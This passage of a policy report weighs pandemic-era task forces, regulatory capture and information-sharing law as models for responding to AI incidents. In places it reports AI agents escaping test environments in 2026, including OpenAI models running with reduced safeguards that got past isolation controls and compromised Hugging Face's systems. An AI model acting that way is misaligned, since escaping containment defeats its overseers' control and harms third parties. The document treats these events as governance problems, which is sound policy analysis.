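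The new steering group was in place by 25 May. Its members included Steve Bates, who ran the trade association for British biotechnology companies, and Clive Dix, who was on secondment from his own company. Dix told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry in 2025 that he quickly built a small team to examine candidate vaccines. Changing the taskforce's membership had taken more than five weeks. Officials might have saved that time by keeping a list of suitable people before the pandemic.

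Like Warp Speed, the taskforce backed a range of vaccines. Its experts could judge a manufacturer's data and production plans, which general civil servants would have found difficult. The steering group could only recommend purchases, and ministers approved the large ones. Ministers could act quickly on its advice because they had money ready, and Bingham told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry in 2025 that a dedicated budget had been "essential".

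The British regulator authorised its first COVID-19 vaccine, Pfizer's, on 2 December 2020, as the UK Covid-19 Inquiry heard when its vaccine hearings opened. It used a temporary route for emergencies. This was 229 days after the taskforce's launch and nine days before the US authorised the same vaccine. The EU followed on 21 December. The 19-day gap between Britain and the EU is too small to credit the taskforce with the vaccine's existence, and it reflects the regulators' procedures as well as the buyers' work. The taskforce probably contributed most by having doses under contract when the regulator made its decision.

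The most authoritative review is the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's fourth report, published on 16 April 2026. In *Module 4 Chair’s Statement*, Hallett, the inquiry's chair, called vaccines one of the pandemic's success stories and praised the taskforce's "excellent work". She also credited decades of earlier research, Britain's existing scientific networks, the government's willingness to fund vaccines that might fail, and the regulator's new approach to authorisation. She did not estimate how much each contributed.

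Hallett cited a study estimating that vaccines saved almost 450,000 lives among people aged 25 and over in England by March 2023. That is the benefit of the whole programme, and most of those lives would probably have been saved without the taskforce, somewhat later. The taskforce's own report is weaker evidence of its quality. It includes a supportive assessment by an outside reviewer, but Bingham had approached the reviewer herself.

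At the end of 2020 the government expected to spend up to £11.7 billion on buying and making vaccines for the UK and vaccinating people in England. Backing several vaccines insures against some of them failing, but if more than one works, a country ends up with doses it does not need. The Treasury covered excess doses in its evidence to *Module 4* of the inquiry (Little, 2025).

Money and urgency alone did not produce good results. The same government gave some sellers of protective equipment a priority lane, wasted billions on that equipment and left frontline workers without enough of it, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Failures and systemic flaws left frontline workers without adequate PPE* (2026). The vaccine team had specialists examine each candidate before ministers paid for it. This seems likely to explain some of the difference, although there were also far fewer serious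 vaccine developers to assess than companies offering masks.

Hallett recommended a permanent panel of pharmaceutical experts to oversee preparations and said pandemic plans should provide for starting specialist taskforces quickly. A comparable plan for AI would list people who can read an agent's logs, assess a model's abilities or shut down a cloud service safely, and who could start work within a day.

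### Money, authority or joint membership?

Advance funding is the most plausible explanation for the speed. It paid for the early vaccine doses and let Airbridge start in a week, while the voluntary agreement offered companies legal protection but no payment. Four cases cannot prove this, though. Governments spent the most on vaccines because the benefits were so large, and companies had strong commercial reasons to hurry with or without a task force.

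Authority made a difference when officials used it. Warp Speed's officials chose the candidates and moved suppliers' orders forward. FEMA formally had final authority over every action under the voluntary agreement, but few trained staff to write plans. In Airbridge, it let distributors make most decisions about who would receive the goods.

Of the task forces' features, joint membership has the least evidence of having saved time. Distributors were in contact with officials from January 2020 and still lacked guidance in March. The vaccine manufacturers did not need committee seats to work quickly, because their contracts specified what to produce and what they would be paid. Industry knowledge did help the British taskforce, but the taskforce got much of it by recruiting individuals. Recruits can still have conflicts of interest, but a government can question one person about shareholdings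 more easily than it can ask a company to ignore its commercial interests.

For AI incidents, advance money would be most useful when several repairs are possible and nobody knows which will work. If attackers were exploiting a flaw in software that hospitals use, an agency with a budget could pay three teams to write different repairs at once, test all three and keep one. This would cost far less than building spare vaccine factories. The Super Intelligence Force has no budget of its own, so another agency would have to pay.

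Money would help much less if a single company lost control of an AI system. If an agent has escaped from a test and the developer can switch it off, the delay comes from deciding to do so and making sure that no copies are still running. An official with clear power to order the shutdown would save more time than a fund or a meeting of the developer's competitors.

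## Do such committees let companies steer their own regulation?

Joint committees bring conflicts of interest into government, but there is little proof that companies used the pandemic committees to change policy. In Australia, where suspicion was strongest, the government kept the records that could have settled the question secret. AI companies were influencing plans for their own regulation well before anyone proposed a crisis committee, which would give them another route to ministers.

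### What counts as capture?

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain their own regulation, and that it works mainly for their benefit. A government can subsidize an industry, limit new competitors, restrict rival products and fix prices, and the industry can give politicians votes and money in return. Stigler noted that the US airline regulator had not approved a new trunk airline since 1938.

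Industries tend to win contests over regulation because their gains are concentrated and the public's losses are spread thinly. If a rule costs 100 million customers $2 a year each and five companies share the proceeds equally, each company gains $40 million a year, which pays for a lot of lobbying, while each customer has little reason to fight over $2.

This account's weakness is that any rule an industry likes can start to look like capture. Rules that prevent crashes, for example, benefit airlines as well as passengers. Some later definitions are broader still. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó's description of capture as the process through which special interests affect state intervention in any form. Under that definition, a patients' charity would have captured the health ministry if it persuaded the ministry to introduce a new cancer screening programme.

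Daniel Carpenter and David Moss proposed a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). Someone who alleges capture has to show three things:

1. There is a public interest at stake, defined clearly enough for others to dispute the definition.
2. Policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. The industry intended the shift, and its actions plausibly caused a good part of it.

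Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, in which the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, in which regulation still helps but less than it should. Weak capture is the more likely danger in a crisis committee. For example, a developer's managers might persuade officials on the committee to take a faulty model offline in four days instead of one.

A conflict of interest is much easier to show than capture, because it exists whenever an adviser has a private interest that could affect the advice, even if the advice is excellent.

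### Four routes to influence

Companies can influence officials with money, through campaign donations or, in a crisis, by paying for things the government urgently needs. The prospect of a job is a less visible influence, because an official who hopes to join an AI company in two years has a reason not to annoy it now, even if the company has offered nothing.

AI companies probably have the most influence over their own regulation through the information they provide. *Law Proofing the Future* argues that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to dominant technology companies for expertise, and that those companies have a stake in the outcome. After an incident, a company could benefit from this without lying, by handing over a million lines of logs and suggesting which forty matter. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner used the term "information capture" in 2010 for a related problem,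 in which an industry sends a regulator so much technical material that only the industry has the resources to keep up.

Some evidence suggests that officials listen to business more than to others. In *A Bias Towards Business?*, Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee (2006) compared more than 30 US federal rules with almost 1,700 public comments on their drafts. Agencies tended to change the final rules in the direction that business commenters wanted, but did not do so for other groups. Business comments may have contained better evidence, so the result shows influence but does not establish capture.

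Officials can also come to share an industry's outlook. In Carpenter and Moss's book, James Kwak described how financial regulators could absorb bankers' views because they saw bankers as peers, respected their success and met them socially. The same could happen faster in a crisis committee, whose members seldom hear from outsiders.

### Australia's commission and the gas plan

The Australian government created the National COVID-19 Coordination Commission on 25 March 2020 to advise on the pandemic's economic and social effects. Prime Minister Scott Morrison chose its members. Its chair, Neville Power, had run the mining company Fortescue and sat on the board of the gas company Strike Energy. Andrew Liveris, who led its manufacturing taskforce, had run the chemicals company Dow and was a director of the oil producer Saudi Aramco.

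A draft taskforce report leaked in May recommended that taxpayers underwrite a large expansion of gas supply. The final version also called for tax incentives, looser regulation and higher charges for pipeline owners, and forecast up to 170,000 manufacturing jobs, according to EcoNews' *Lib-Nat government urged by COVID taskforce to support new gas projects*. Four months after the leak, the government announced its own gas plan. If the taskforce caused a shift in policy, comparing that plan with the government's position before the commission existed should reveal it.

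| | Government deal, January 2020 | Taskforce advice, May 2020 | Government plan, September 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply | New South Wales to help bring 70 petajoules more a year to market | Underwrite supply from several new fields | $28.3 million for plans to open five gas basins |
| Pipelines | No gas pipeline measure announced | Public help to build interstate pipelines | Step in if private investors don't, possibly by underwriting projects |
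| Pipeline charges | No measure announced | Let owners charge more | Change the rules to promote competition |

The September measures come from the Prime Minister of Australia's *Gas-fired recovery* (2020), and the January figure from The Australian Pipeliner's *Morrison unveils $2bn energy deal*. Morrison signed the January deal with New South Wales eight weeks before the commission began, and said then that no credible plan to cut emissions and hold down prices could do without more gas, so his government already favoured gas. The later plan most clearly resembles the commission's advice in its public support for pipelines, which *Letter from Australia* (Kemp, 2020) also identifies as the commission's advice to Morrison. The government went against the commission's advice on pipeline charges.

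There is a reasonable case that Australia's gas-fired recovery policy was against the public interest. The Grattan Institute's independent analysis, *Flame out* (2020), called hopes for such a recovery misplaced because east-coast gas would keep getting more expensive and Australia had to cut emissions. But it also found many of the plan's market reforms sensible.

The third part of the test is the hardest to meet. The industry was divided, and the gas producers' own association said the leaked draft included "ideas that just won't work" and warned that intervention could discourage investment. The taskforce wanted cheap gas, which would have helped manufacturers that buy a lot of it more than the companies that sell it. *'Gas has chosen itself'* (2026), a study of political language around the plan, likewise treats the gas-fired recovery as something the Morrison government itself constructed.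 The evidence supports a clear conflict of interest and a plausible influence on pipeline policy, but not capture.

Secrecy prevents a firmer answer. Commissioners declared their interests to the prime minister's department, but the commission would not disclose them to a Senate inquiry, The Canberra Times reported. Members of the manufacturing taskforce did not have to declare theirs, according to RenewEconomy's *Covid Commission ignores conflict of interest issues of pro-gas taskforce*. Officials also withheld the commission's advice as confidential to cabinet. The government disbanded the commission in May 2021 and deleted its website a month later.

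The Senate committee asked the government to publish the commission's reports and its members' declarations. When the Australian Government (2024) answered the committee's interim report of December 2020, it said too much time had passed for a substantive response. By then Katy Gallagher, who had chaired the inquiry, was the finance minister.

By turning to pipelines, the commission also drifted far from its original task, since pipelines last for decades and could do nothing for a shortage in 2020. An AI committee could likewise start by identifying which models share a flaw and end up advising on who should need a licence to train a model.

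### Britain's priority lane

In spring 2020 the British government received thousands of offers of protective equipment, and officials set up a separate lane for offers that came through ministers, members of parliament and senior officials. The National Audit Office found in *Investigation into government procurement during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020) that 47 of the 493 suppliers in the lane won contracts (about 9.5%), compared with 104 of the 14,892 outside it (about 0.7%).

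The gap does not show that connections won the contracts. People with good contacts may also have been better at finding masks, and officials said the lane gathered the more credible offers. But the auditors found that officials had recorded who made the referral in fewer than half of the cases, which makes that explanation hard to check.

Two campaign groups took the government to court over contracts worth nearly £600 million with PestFix, a pest control firm, and Ayanda Capital, an investment firm. In January 2022 the High Court ruled that the "VIP" lane had broken the legal duty to treat suppliers equally. Local Government Lawyer (2022) reported that the judge also concluded that the same companies would probably have won the contracts without the lane, and made no formal declaration of illegality. *High Court finds Government PPE 'VIP' lane for politically connected suppliers 'unlawful'*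 (2022), by the Good Law Project, one of the claimants, stresses the judge's remark that "the illegality is marked by this judgment".

The ruling therefore gave each side some support. The first part of the test is easy to apply here, because the law already defined the public interest as equal treatment, and the lane clearly departed from it. But the court's view of the contracts weakens the claim that the lane changed who got the money. Officials also created the lane themselves to cope with a flood of offers, so the suppliers' lobbying did not obviously cause it. The lane was unlawful favouritism in purchasing, but it falls short of capture. The public did not get good value either way, since the court noted, according to Hello Rayo's *High Court rules PPE contract 'VIP' lane was unlawful*, that the NHS could not use much of what the two firms supplied.

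An AI committee could end up giving its member companies priority. A member developer might learn the same evening whether it can restart a system, while a startup with the same problem waits for a reply from a general inbox.

### Warp Speed's chief adviser

Moncef Slaoui, who advised Operation Warp Speed on which vaccines to back, had led vaccine research at GlaxoSmithKline and sat on Moderna's board until he took the job. The government hired him as a contractor for one dollar. US law bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their own finances unless they get a waiver, but that rule and the related disclosure requirements generally don't apply to contractors.

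The *New York Times* reported in May 2020 that Slaoui held Moderna stock options worth about $12 million and GlaxoSmithKline shares worth about $10 million. He sold the Moderna holdings, kept the GlaxoSmithKline shares and promised to give away any gain on them. That July, Warp Speed agreed to pay about $2 billion for a vaccine that GlaxoSmithKline was developing with Sanofi.

Slaoui's conflict of interest was serious, and the form of his contract kept the usual rules from dealing with it. But nobody has shown that it changed policy, so it does not establish capture. Warp Speed backed six vaccine candidates and wanted a spread of technologies, which gave it good reasons to include Sanofi's. Regulators first authorised the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines, and as far as is known, Slaoui no longer had a stake in either company by then. If the government had required him to sell all his holdings,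 it could have had the same expertise with fewer doubts about his impartiality, though he might have refused the job.

### Would AI companies regulate themselves?

The main proposal for AI is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private self-regulatory organisation funded by US brokerage firms. FINRA writes rules for those firms and disciplines them under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

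The idea spread quickly. According to Lawfare, one of its contributors proposed an AI version in April 2026, Google adopted the structure in its own policy framework in June, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published an essay supporting it in July. Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan. The SEC would oversee the new body, according to Fortune (2026). *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (eNCA, 2026) reported that by September the largest AI companies were working on their own standards body. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reported that, under the Super Intelligence Force, Clayton may allow industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards.

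The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) describes, and opposes, a version in which companies would have to join the organisation and help fund it. Companies would submit their models for examination before release, and the organisation would keep monitoring the models afterwards. Its rules would have the force of law. A company could appeal the organisation's decisions to the supervising agency and then to a federal court, and the agency could veto or direct the organisation's actions. Hassabis's version adds a board of independent technical experts, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

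Supporters argue that AI changes faster than federal agencies can write rules. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) accepts this argument, though a year earlier the newspaper had published a case for abolishing such bodies as opaque and unaccountable. The Washington Legal Foundation goes further and argues that FINRA itself is unconstitutional.

FINRA's history suggests that government supervision of self-regulation tends to tighten. Brokers founded its predecessor in 1939. According to the Cato Institute, the industry's policing did not fully meet investors' needs, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC more power to change the private bodies' rules and enforce the law directly. That outcome is reassuring, but it took 36 years.

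Two features of the design could let companies influence regulation in the way Stigler described. The largest companies would provide most of the funding, and their engineers would probably help write the tests, so the tests may suit the way those companies already work. Compulsory membership could keep competitors who can't afford it out of the market. A strong supervising agency and an independent board would limit both problems if the agency employs people who can judge the tests.

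A self-regulatory organisation would also be an awkward choice for a crisis committee. If it had approved a model that later broke into a hospital network, its staff would have a reason to call the failure unforeseeable. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026) that self-regulation can work but needs the government and other affected groups to take part.

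### Sacks's charge against Amodei

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a different plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

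Sacks had made the same kind of argument in October about a bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations as a frontier model, and Sacks warned that it would eventually cover much smaller companies, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The worry about fixed costs is sound, since a $5 million assessment would cost 0.05% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and 25% for one that earns $20 million.

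By Carpenter and Moss's test, however, the charge of regulatory capture is premature. Congress has passed no such law, so policy has not shifted towards anyone. Amodei's plan would also let the government stop Anthropic's own training runs, which a company that only wanted protection would be unlikely to seek. A stronger objection is that a leading company gains when everyone has to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is ahead and preparing to sell shares to the public.

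Karpf and Sacks both distrust Amodei but draw opposite conclusions. Karpf thinks a race among companies with few restraints is the worst arrangement, and objects to the industry policing itself. According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), Sacks wants product liability, the threat of lawsuits over harm, to discipline companies instead of an approval system. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) reported that he has also said developers are responsible for making their technology safe and that the fears are "becoming a panic".

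Weak regulation can be a form of capture too, if companies lobbied for it. Liability also applies after the harm, and a court may take years to decide who pays, so it gives nobody the power to stop an agent that is already loose. Of the two plans, a body that companies fund and staff would leave them with more control than Amodei's, which gives the government the power to block training.

### What is known about AI companies' influence

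Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts worried mostly that capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some goals over others. They named these channels of influence most often:

| Channel | Interviews that mentioned it, of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
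| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Managing information | 9 |
| Officials' respect for the industry's status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

The interviews record a small group's opinions about how influence works, not how much any policy changed, and they took place before the events of 2026. They still suggest where to look, and agenda-setting is the channel that best fits what has happened since. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published frameworks for federal regulation in June 2026, and within weeks the White House was reviewing a plan with the structure Google had adopted. But the idea had appeared in Lawfare before Google took it up, and Bessent may have been working on it before Hassabis's essay.

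Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argued in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that companies can use voluntary safety practices to steer attention away from binding rules. By contrast, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology firms have seldom lobbied for rules that keep out competitors, and that a central AI regulator would face pressure from many others, including lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies whose work AI threatens. The claim about lobbying is the weaker of the two now that AI companies are proposing rules for their own industry. Because other groups would also apply pressure, keeping AI companies off a committee would not make it neutral.

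### The cost of excluding people who know the industry

Officials who know little about an industry also regulate it badly. FEMA, for example, planned its airlift without checking distributors' stocks. In an AI incident, an official who doesn't understand how copies of a model run across data centres might order one server shut down and think the problem was over.

This is a good reason to include industry expertise, but a weaker reason to give companies a vote. Wei and colleagues recommended building technical expertise inside government and civil society, which would take years. Until then, a government can hire people who have left the industry, as Britain did for its vaccine taskforce, or ask company engineers to explain the evidence while officials make the decision.

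### Which safeguards would help?

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, but in Australia only a government department could read the declarations, so outsiders couldn't check them. A public register should cover everyone who gives advice, including members of sub-groups, and list their shares, recent employers and any jobs they have been promised.

Even full disclosure of conflicts of interest has limits. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), an experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, participants estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was high. Advisers without that incentive suggested about $16 on average, those with an undisclosed conflict about $20, and those who had to disclose the conflict about $24. Disclosure seems to have made the advisers feel freer to exaggerate, and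 the participants did not discount the advice enough. Students estimating the value of coins are in a very different position from ministers, but the result is a warning against relying on disclosure alone.

**Recusal** means stepping aside from a decision that affects one's own interests. Power told the Senate inquiry that he had not attended a Strike Energy board meeting or voted on its affairs since joining the commission, according to Energy News Bulletin's *Power asks committee to ignore leaked report*. Staying out of the company's decisions did not keep him out of the commission's advice on gas, where the public needed protection.

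Recusal works best for narrow decisions, such as whether to buy one firm's vaccine. It is harder in AI because there are so few frontier developers. If OpenAI's managers leave the room while the committee decides whether to suspend an OpenAI model, the remaining members may include rivals who would gain customers from a long suspension. All the developers should therefore supply facts and answer technical questions, but none should vote on a measure against any developer.

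Mixed membership gives seats to groups that bear the consequences, such as hospitals, unions and consumer groups. They can do little with a seat if they can't interpret the evidence, so they need the same documents as the companies and money for their own technical advisers. Researchers with industry grants don't balance the companies' influence, since many of Wei's experts named academics as a channel for it. A larger committee is also slower, so there is a case for letting a few officials act first and having the full committee review their decision within days.

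Separating responders from regulators addresses the danger most specific to AI, that a company will use an emergency to shape permanent rules. In US air safety, for example, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but cannot write aviation rules, which is another agency's job. The board keeps out lawyers and insurers but invites the aircraft's maker to send engineers, who help gather facts. The maker therefore learns early what went wrong, but the board decides the probable cause without it.

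An AI committee could divide the work the same way. Its members would stop the harm and give the regulator a factual account. Proposals for new rules would go through the ordinary public process, where opponents can see and answer them. Company staff who serve on the committee could agree not to lobby on AI rules for a year afterwards. The Super Intelligence Force instead combines incident reporting with policy advice and, through Ferguson's other job, an investigation. If the Force continues after its 120 days, the simplest change would be to move the reporting channel to an agency that neither writes the rules nor brings the cases.

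## How can rival companies share information safely?

US law makes it fairly safe for rival companies to warn each other and the government about hacking, but the protection expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it again. Warnings about other AI incidents have much weaker protection. Participation in the main federal scheme for sharing cyber threat information fell by more than half while its protections stayed the same, which suggests that legal protection alone does not keep companies sharing.

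### What companies fear

Suppose an AI developer discovers that its agent can escape from a common type of test environment. Rivals that use similar environments would benefit from knowing immediately, but the developer's lawyers might advise it to wait.

Rival companies may worry about antitrust law, under which competitors who conspire can owe their victims three times the damage. A plain technical warning carries little of this risk. The US antitrust authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The risk grows when companies act on the warning together. If four developers agree to delay their next models until they have repaired their test environments, customers could claim that the developers agreed to restrict supply.

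The lawyers may also worry about trade secrets. A useful description of the escape could reveal which tools the agent has and how the company trains it. If a federal agency holds the description, a competitor can ask for it under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. The law exempts trade secrets, but the company can't be sure officials will agree with it about what counts as one.

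Finally, a regulator or a plaintiff might use the report against the company. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026) acknowledges that the company's models were running with reduced safeguards when they got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anyone suing over that incident would want to quote that acknowledgment.

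| Fear | Legal device | What the device leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Antitrust liability | A competition-law exemption, as for the Australian fuel companies and under section 708 | Coordination beyond the permitted purpose |
| Loss of trade secrets | Exemption from public records requests, limits on use, or anonymous totals, as in FLOW | Rivals' staff cannot forget what they have read |
| Use by regulators or plaintiffs | A safe harbour, meaning protection from some legal consequences for reporting in good faith | In most designs, other evidence of the same event |

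Each safeguard addresses only one of the fears that keep companies from sharing information. An antitrust exemption, for example, does not protect a developer if a hospital sues it over stolen records.

### The 2015 Act

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 combines all three devices. It covers defensive measures and "cyber threat indicators", technical details that help identify an attack, such as the address of a server the attackers use. A company may share these with other companies or the federal government after removing personal information unrelated to the threat.

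Under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, companies can exchange cybersecurity information without violating antitrust law, although price-fixing remains illegal. The information is exempt from public records requests, and sharing it does not waive legal privileges, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*. Agencies may not use it to regulate the company's lawful activities, and courts must dismiss lawsuits over the sharing itself if the company followed the Act's rules. The Act also protects companies that monitor networks for attacks, because that monitoring might otherwise break wiretapping or surveillance rules, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026).

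These protections cover sharing but not the event that led to it. If a hospital ignored a known flaw for a year and lost its patients' records, the patients can still sue, even if the hospital promptly shared the attackers' address.

The Act covers some AI incidents better than others. If an agent breaks into a server, the addresses and methods it used probably count as threat indicators, but an agent that submits false forms on a public website may leave no such indicators. The Act would not protect a company that shared a finding that a new model could help someone design a pathogen, because that finding does not concern computer security.

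### Two lapses and three extensions

Congress gave the Act a ten-year life and has kept it going since 2025 with short extensions, usually attached to funding bills.

| Period | Status |
|---|---|
| To 30 September 2025 | In force |
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | Extended |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed |
| 3 February to 30 September 2026 | Extended |
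| 1 October to 11 December 2026 | Extended |

The dates come from Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026*, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025), Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*, and DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026).

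According to Brown's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, Congress backdated the February renewal to the law's original expiry date. That protects companies that kept sharing information during the lapses, but it came too late to help a lawyer deciding in October 2025 whether to let a warning go out. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine told companies to prepare for another lapse and review how they share information.

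The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* warned that companies' exchange of threat information "may collapse" without the Act's explicit permissions. The Act lapsed twice, once for about six weeks and once for about four days, but both lapses were too short to test that prediction. It is unclear how many warnings companies held back during them.

Banks, utilities and others asked Congress to extend the protections through 2035 in the annual defence bill, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The White House has also wanted a ten-year renewal. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*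 (2026). So the Act's future depends partly on a dispute that has little to do with threat data. If a major AI incident began on 10 December, the companies responding could lose their legal protection the next day.

### What did companies share?

Under the Act, the cybersecurity agency CISA runs Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service that passes threat indicators directly between computers. Nextgov reported in 2018 that only six organisations outside the federal government were contributing data, though many more received it. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, reported in 2024 that the number of participants fell from about 300 in 2020 to about 135 in 2022. The number of indicators shared fell by 93% over the same period, largely because one federal agency stopped sending its data. The auditors also found that CISA had no plan for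 recruiting contributors.

The Act was in force throughout those years, so a change in legal protection cannot explain the decline. Companies may have received too little useful information. Attackers can change servers in a day, and commercial security firms sell threat data that they have already checked and sorted. Companies also have little reason to contribute when they can see the data without doing so. FLOW avoids that problem by showing its totals only to the firms that supply data.

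CISA started the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative in August 2021 to connect analysts as well as computers. Its first members included Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Verizon, alongside federal agencies such as the NSA and the FBI, and it grew to well over 100 organisations. It is in effect a standing coordinating committee, whose members exchange findings in shared online channels and write joint plans for emergencies.

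Its best-known test came that December, when researchers revealed Log4Shell, a serious flaw in software that many programs use to keep logs. Members compared the attacks they were seeing, and CISA published a running list of affected products. A federal review board reported in July 2022 that it knew of no significant attacks on critical infrastructure through the flaw. Other efforts may also explain this, since the software's maintainers had already issued a fix and security firms were publicising the danger. The Collaborative probably helped organisations find out which of their products were affected, but there is no good estimate of how much time it saved them.

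In 2024 CISA's own advisory committee recommended that the Collaborative set clearer criteria for joining and focus more on operations. In 2025 the Collaborative lost much of its contract staff when their contracts expired, and presumably lost many working relationships too.

### Rehearsing an AI incident

The Collaborative held two tabletop exercises on AI in 2024, in which participants talked through an imaginary emergency. The June exercise took place at Microsoft's office in Reston. In September, about 150 people, including officials from other countries, met at the San Francisco headquarters of Scale AI, which supplies training data for AI models, to work through a simulated incident at a financial services firm.

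CISA used the lessons to write the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, published in January 2025. It lists what a company should send after an incident, such as how it found the problem, which AI systems were affected and what it has done so far. It also explains what CISA does next, from checking the information to warning others. Companies can mark their reports with colour codes that limit how widely recipients may share them. These codes ease fears of losing trade secrets, but they are a convention. The legal protection comes from the 2015 Act.

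The playbook was available well before AI agents began escaping from tests in the summer of 2026. Yet OpenAI and other companies often disclosed these escapes weeks or months later, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them, according to The Express Tribune. Some companies may have told officials privately much sooner, but the voluntary checklist did not produce prompt public disclosure. Because it was written for cybersecurity incidents, a company could reasonably have thought it did not apply to an agent misbehaving in the company's own test.

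### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

AI developers also have a private arrangement. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information about the most serious risks. The Forum tested it among its six member companies. The information has to fall into one of three categories:

- **Vulnerabilities and exploitable flaws**, such as a new jailbreak or a way of corrupting training data.
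- **Threats**, such as a group trying to steal or manipulate a model.
- **Capabilities of concern**, such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons, hack systems or act autonomously.

The agreement therefore covers dangerous abilities that have nothing to do with hacking, which the 2015 Act does not.

Recipients may use the information for only nine purposes, all related to safety or security. These include testing models, improving safeguards, detecting threats and doing safety research. For example, if Anthropic tells Google about a jailbreak, Google may test its own models against it and train them to resist it, but may not tell customers that Anthropic's model is easier to fool.

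For incident response, the agreement permits members to use shared information to improve their plans in advance. Members could still use a warning during an incident to detect an attack or repair their own systems, but the agreement does not describe a joint decision to suspend a model or warn the public.

A contract like this addresses the concern about trade secrets, because a company that misuses a rival's information breaches its agreement with five other companies whose cooperation it needs. The Forum also designed its system to comply with antitrust law, but it cannot exempt its members from that law. A private contract also cannot stop regulators from investigating or customers from suing, because they did not sign it.

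The Forum reported in May 2026 that the first year's results were promising, and that shared information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". It did not say how many warnings were shared or describe any particular improvement. The companies may have good reasons to keep the details secret, but they could publish how many warnings they shared and how long each took to reach the other members. Without such figures, outsiders have to rely on the members' own claims that the agreement works.

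Governments did not receive information under the agreement. The Forum was still exploring how to share with them and how to admit other frontier developers. xAI, which signed the White House accord in September, was not among the six. Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's agents attacked in the year's best-known incident, was not a member either, so it had no access to the channel.

### The November argument over liability

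In October, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the Super Intelligence Force warned developers of unspecified consequences if they did not report and fix incidents (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). Some of the applications were months old by then, so officials had reason to complain about delay. But other companies could conclude that reporting late was riskier than not reporting at all.

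The Force changed its approach at a White House meeting on 12 November. It urged agencies to give companies at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility if they voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith, according to Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push* (2026), a summary of a think tank's newsletter. According to *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, an unnamed official said that existing standards for taking action over cybersecurity incidents may be outdated and discourage companies from sharing.

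Accounts differ on who would benefit. 金融界 described an incentive for AI developers, Newsroom America described relief for companies affected by AI-driven attacks, and The Express Tribune described protection for operators of critical infrastructure. The distinction matters because a bank that reports an attack by someone else's AI agent is mainly a victim, and punishing it may only delay the warning to other banks. The agent's developer, however, is the source of the harm, and the threat of punishment is one of its reasons to be careful.

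The proposal would also offer limited protection, because it is only a recommendation to agencies and covers only regulators' actions. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs could presumably still sue, so a developer that mainly fears lawsuits would gain little.

### The case for a safe harbour, and the risk

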